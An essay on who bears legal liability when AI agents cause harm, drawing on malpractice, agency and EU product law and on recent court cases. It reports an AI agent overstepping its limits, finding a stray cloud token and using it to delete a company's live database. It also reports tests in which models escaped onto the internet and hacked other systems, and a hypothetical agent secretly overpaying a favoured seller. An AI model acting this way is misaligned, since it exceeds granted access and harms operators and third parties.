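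Product liability can win large payments for patients when they know which product they have and its maker is rich. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle the claims of roughly 8,000 Americans who had had their ASR hip implants replaced, an average of about $300,000 each.

Few surgeons could pay such sums themselves, so the law or their hospital commonly requires them to carry insurance. This protects patients, but it can weaken the surgeon's incentive to be careful, because premiums depend largely on speciality and location, and a careless surgeon may pay much the same as a careful one. Insurers' files are also a useful record of what goes wrong. In the 1980s American anaesthetists studied closed insurance claims and found many patients who had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they weren't breathing properly. The profession adopted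 monitoring standards, and serious injuries fell, although equipment was also improving at the time.

### Most negligent injuries lead to no claim

The Harvard Medical Practice Study compared the records of about 31,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims across the state. Its reviewers found 280 patients injured by negligence, eight of whom had filed a claim. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the share who filed was about 1.5%.

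Some of the errors also favor patients. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* points out that defendants pay many invalid claims, and that the sums may reflect the severity of the injury more than the doctor's performance. It adds that some patients sue just to find out whether anyone was negligent.

Suppose a negligent injury costs a patient $100,000, and those responsible pay for 2% of such injuries. Their expected cost per injury is

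0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000

If one in 50 injuries leads to a payout, a hospital can expect to pay an average of $2,000 for an injury that costs the patient $100,000. A hospital that thought only about money would therefore refuse to spend $5,000 to prevent that injury. To correct this through damages alone, courts would have to award 50 times the harm, or $5 million, in each successful case. Doctors have other reasons to be careful, including concern for their patients and the misery of being sued, so the real incentive is greater than $2,000.

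Even so, the incentive seems weak in practice. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no association between malpractice risk and the quality of care. Of 12 studies that used measures such as patient satisfaction and safety indicators, seven found no association and five found one in some of their analyses. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) explains that the studies measured risk by factors such as the number of claims, the price of insurance and changes in state law. They therefore compare places with more liability to places with less, and don't show what would happen if patients couldn't sue at all.

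The clinical standards that doctors are legally held to may matter more for the quality of treatment than how much they pay in damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found signs that treatment improved after reforms that held doctors to higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it got worse after states capped some kinds of damages.

Fear of lawsuits can also lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. The review *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine* argues that liability risk can be harmful for this reason. A developer could similarly protect itself by making the manager confirm all 1,080 actions her agent takes in three hours, then blaming her for the mistake she missed.

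### Judging carelessness without a profession

Suppose the office agent shortens the guests' allergy list before sending it to the caterer and leaves out one woman's nut allergy. She eats a pastry at the open day and ends up in hospital.

The company invited the guest and fed her, so it owed her a duty of care, just as it would have if a human assistant had typed the list. That part of malpractice law carries over unchanged to AI agents. The former employee has a weaker claim, because courts are often reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, though privacy law may help her.

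Breach is harder to establish. Surgeons can testify about how competent surgeons operate, but no profession has settled how a competent person runs an agent. One expert might say that somebody should have compared the two lists, and another might say that nobody does this.

Courts can still decide such cases, because outside the professions they ask what a reasonable person would have done. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula, under which skipping a precaution is careless if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose it takes the manager a minute, worth 50 cents, to read the open day announcement. If one announcement in 10,000 exposes somebody to a loss of $50,000, then P × L is $5, and she is careless not to read it. But if victims recover their losses only 2% of the time, her own expected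 cost is 10 cents, so she has no financial reason to spend the minute, even though she would be legally negligent not to.

The formula also needs a value for P, and without a count of how often agents publish things, nobody can give one.

Following common practice doesn't always protect a defendant from liability. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug companies supplied radios. An operator who never checks an AI agent's work may likewise be held liable, even if most other operators don't check either. Courts usually defer more to customs among doctors. Agents have no equivalent profession whose customs courts could defer to, so claims about them are unpredictable but still possible.

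Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That would help the guest, but it comes close to treating a bad result as proof of carelessness, which malpractice law tries to avoid. A written standard would be fairer to both sides. It could require a spending limit, a way to stop the agent, and a human check before the agent passes on health information or publishes private details.

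Companies have a reason to write such a standard. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that good industry practice can protect a firm in court. Its example is eBay, which won a case that the jeweller Tiffany brought over counterfeit goods, partly because eBay spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety. An industry that writes its own standard may set it too low, but the tugboat case suggests that courts needn't accept it.

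The learned intermediary rule carries over only in part. A developer could reasonably expect a software firm with its own engineers to understand a technical warning and limit the agent accordingly. The manager with a $20 subscription has no technical training, and she can't learn which list to check from a notice that agents make mistakes. If courts excused the developer because it had warned her, the guest would be left with a claim against a manager who lacked the knowledge the rule depends on.

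### Several causes of one deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent, a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a problem with its login credentials while working on a test system. It found an access token for the company's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to erase the storage that held the live database, which had its backups stored close by.

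A lawyer could argue that the developer's model should not have guessed, that the tool maker should have blocked the deletion, that PocketOS should not have left the token in a file, or that the cloud provider should have asked for confirmation. Any one of these precautions might have saved the data. The law can hold several parties liable for the same harm, as it does when both a surgeon and an implant maker are at fault, but how much the victim recovers can depend on the rules for dividing damages. Suppose a car rental firm lost $100,000 and a court put 40% of the blame on an operator with no money. The firm would recover at most $60,000 in places where each defendant pays only its own share, but it would recover everything in places where it can collect the whole sum from any defendant, as long as one of them could pay.

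Proving what a precaution would have changed may be easier for an AI agent than in surgery, because investigators can replay the agent's task. Suppose they give the same model the allergy list again, and it drops an allergy in 30 of 1,000 runs with the company's instructions but in only 10 of 1,000 with clearer ones. Clearer instructions would then have prevented about two-thirds of the failures, which is enough for a court that asks whether they would more likely than not have prevented this one. Investigators can run this test only if someone kept the logs and the developer can still run the model.

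### When an agent makes a deal

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal. Riedl and Desai use this law to examine what happens when software takes the agent's place.

A human agent can do what the principal asked and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the job requires. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal allows up to $100 for an overnight delivery. An agent who pays $95 for a reliable courier has acted within that authority, even if the post would have cost $75. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally. Software doesn't fear punishment and has no money, so someone else has to pay the $50.

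The law also protects the other party to a deal. If a company gives someone a job title and an email signature, a supplier may rely on that person's authority to place orders, even if the company privately told them to spend less. The office agent writes from the company's address and pays with its card. If it orders 400 lunches instead of 40, the company will probably have to pay the caterer, unless the caterer should have spotted the mistake. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) notes that under a uniform American law on electronic transactions, a contract formed by an electronic agent binds the person behind the agent, even if that person didn't know about the contract. This protection carries over almost unchanged, as long as the caterer knows who the customer is.

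When a human agent hides that they are acting for someone else, the supplier can sue the agent. Software can't be sued, and Riedl and Desai suggest that courts may instead hold developers responsible if they hide an agent's existence or whom it works for. They are otherwise fairly optimistic about online shopping, because the buyer's bank can often reverse a mistaken payment. But a reversal only moves the loss to the seller, such as a caterer who may already have made 400 lunches.

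They also note that software may breach a duty of loyalty without anyone noticing. A shopping agent might find an item for $425 but buy it for $450 because the company running the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would break the law, but it isn't settled who would be liable when software does it.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software. They would use that law as a list of harms to prevent, mostly through technical limits on what an agent can do. Penalties don't work on software as they do on people, but they work on the company that runs it.

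The guest and the former employee made no deal with anyone, so contract rules don't help them. A legislature could help by borrowing the rule that makes hospitals answer for their staff. The operator would be liable whenever a human assistant who did the same thing would have been negligent. Courts could apply this standard of care to ordinary office work at once, since they can easily decide whether a competent assistant would have dropped a nut allergy from a list. It would work less well for jobs that no human assistant could do, such as handling thousands of messages in an hour.

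### Courts reject the defence that the AI did it

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. A consumer association had sued over what the company's website chatbot, which answered questions and could arrange appointments, had said. In April 2025 the chatbot stated that the two managing directors, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification.

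Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on accurate material. The judges treated the false answers as the company's own conduct. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the test was whether the company was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it. The company had shown that it had this influence when, after the complaint, it added an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false answers.

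The judges added that Aesthetify would also have lost under a test of reasonable care. People considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company could easily have prepared the chatbot for that question before launch. This reasoning supplies a small part of the missing standard of care by requiring operators to test their systems on the requests customers are bound to make. It offers less guidance for an office agent, which may next be given a task nobody foresaw.

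The court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000. It also ordered the company to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. No patient received compensation. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) considers the ruling consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, although no such policy existed. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

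Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, a Munich court granted an injunction against Google, whose AI search summaries had falsely linked publishers to scams. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the judges held Google directly liable because the summaries made claims that appeared in none of the pages they cited. The court also rejected the argument that users should have checked the facts themselves. So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google planned to appeal.

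All three cases concern false statements, and none involves an agent carrying out a long chain of actions. But the reasoning about control applies whether software writes a sentence or sends a payment. The chairman of America's Federal Trade Commission has also refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. An operator who configures an agent and can switch it off is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software.

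### Product liability and lost money

The guest with the nut allergy may find it simpler to blame the product, because she wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that Europe has had such rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will then be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, though not for lost money. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses.

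The directive explicitly treats software as a product. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and allows courts, in some cases, to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The guest would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. What people are entitled to expect is fairly clear for an agent sold to handle catering, but much less clear for one sold to handle everything. The directive doesn't cover open-source software that people supply outside a business, so it may not cover some agents that volunteers build.

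| What the office agent does | Contract and agency law | Negligence | New EU product rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 400 lunches instead of 40 | The company probably has to pay the caterer | Rarely needed | No, because the loss is only money |
| Drops a nut allergy, and a guest goes to hospital | Little help to the guest | Yes, if skipping a check was careless | Yes, if the agent was defective |
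| Publishes the former employee's town, and she pays to move | No help | Uncertain, though privacy law may apply | Not for the cost of moving alone |

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with negligence claims by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

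Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which everyone would blame on the manufacturer. The new product rules already cover much of what she describes, and the bigger gap is for people such as the former employee, whose losses are financial. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But that law mainly imposes duties and fines on companies, and the fines go to governments, so they don't compensate people for losses such as the cost of a move.

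American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot that a 14-year-old boy had used before his suicide. The judge allowed the claims only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

### Harm that remains after reasonable care

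*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes tests in the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the open internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Everyone knew which companies had run the models, and both could pay, but it was still unclear whether either was liable.

The main American hacking law requires intent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, law professor Gabriel Weil thinks an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anybody being liable under current law. A victim can sue for negligence without proving intent, but only if the developer was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

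Suppose operators take every reasonable precaution and one agent task in a million still causes $10,000 of harm. If 100,000 companies each run 50 tasks a day, agents will cause harm five times a day, for a daily loss of $50,000. Under a negligence rule, the victims bear all of that loss, and the companies have no financial reason to use agents less or to look for safeguards beyond what courts already expect. Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, would put the cost on the people who profit from the tasks. But it could also discourage useful products, and a developer might have to pay for an operator's foolish choices.

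American politicians disagree about how far developers' liability should extend. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers liability to new regulation and told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Only Trahan's draft covers losses that occur even when everyone has been careful. If the White House wants lawsuits to take the place of new regulation, it needs something like her draft, because the existing rules leave some victims with nobody to sue.

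### Insuring a fault that every office shares

Insurance could cover damages that a small company has promised to pay but may not have the money for, as it does for surgeons. But ordinary business policies may not cover harm caused by agents. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, for use from January 2026. A manager who assumes that the company's general policy covers her agent might not discover the gap until the guest makes a claim.

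Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a shared agent can have the same flaw in every office. Suppose each of the 10,000 offices has a 1% chance of a blind spot for duplicate invoices, and each blind spot leads to a $50,000 claim. With human assistants, the insurer can expect to pay about $5 million and will almost never pay more than $6.5 million. With one shared agent, the expected cost is the same, but there is a 1% chance of a $500 million bill. An insurer that charged premiums high enough to comfortably cover the human assistants could still be bankrupted by the shared agent.

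An insurer could make this risk manageable by restricting what it covers. If every agent had a hard limit of $200 on mistaken payments, 10,000 simultaneous failures would cost at most $2 million. Doctronic's malpractice policy covers its prescription system in Utah, which has a similarly narrow function. Insurers could also set part of the missing standard of care by offering lower premiums to operators who require human checks and keep logs. They would first need claims data, which policies that exclude AI don't produce.

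### Operators nobody can find, or who can't pay

Even a perfect standard of care doesn't help a victim if nobody can identify the defendant, as with the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun. A victim can sometimes ask a court to make a website or model provider reveal its customer's name. That may work if the operator paid by card, but not if they run a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

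Other operators are easy to find but have too little money to pay damages. If the guest wins $200,000 from a company with $10,000 in the bank and no insurance, she will recover very little unless she can also sue the software firm or the developer. The threat of a lawsuit is also weak, because the company can't lose more than it has.

Road accidents pose the same problem. British drivers must have insurance, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. A legislature could require insurance for agents that spend other people's money or publish text, and charge insurers or developers for a similar fund. A levy of ten cents a month on 10 million subscriptions would raise $12 million a year, enough for 60 awards of $200,000.

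The fund would need rules about which harms qualify, and claimants would have to prove that an agent was involved, which is harder than proving that a car hit them. The fund could pay for the former employee's move even if nobody found out who ran the agent. But it would not deter an anonymous operator, who would lose no money and could start another agent the same day.
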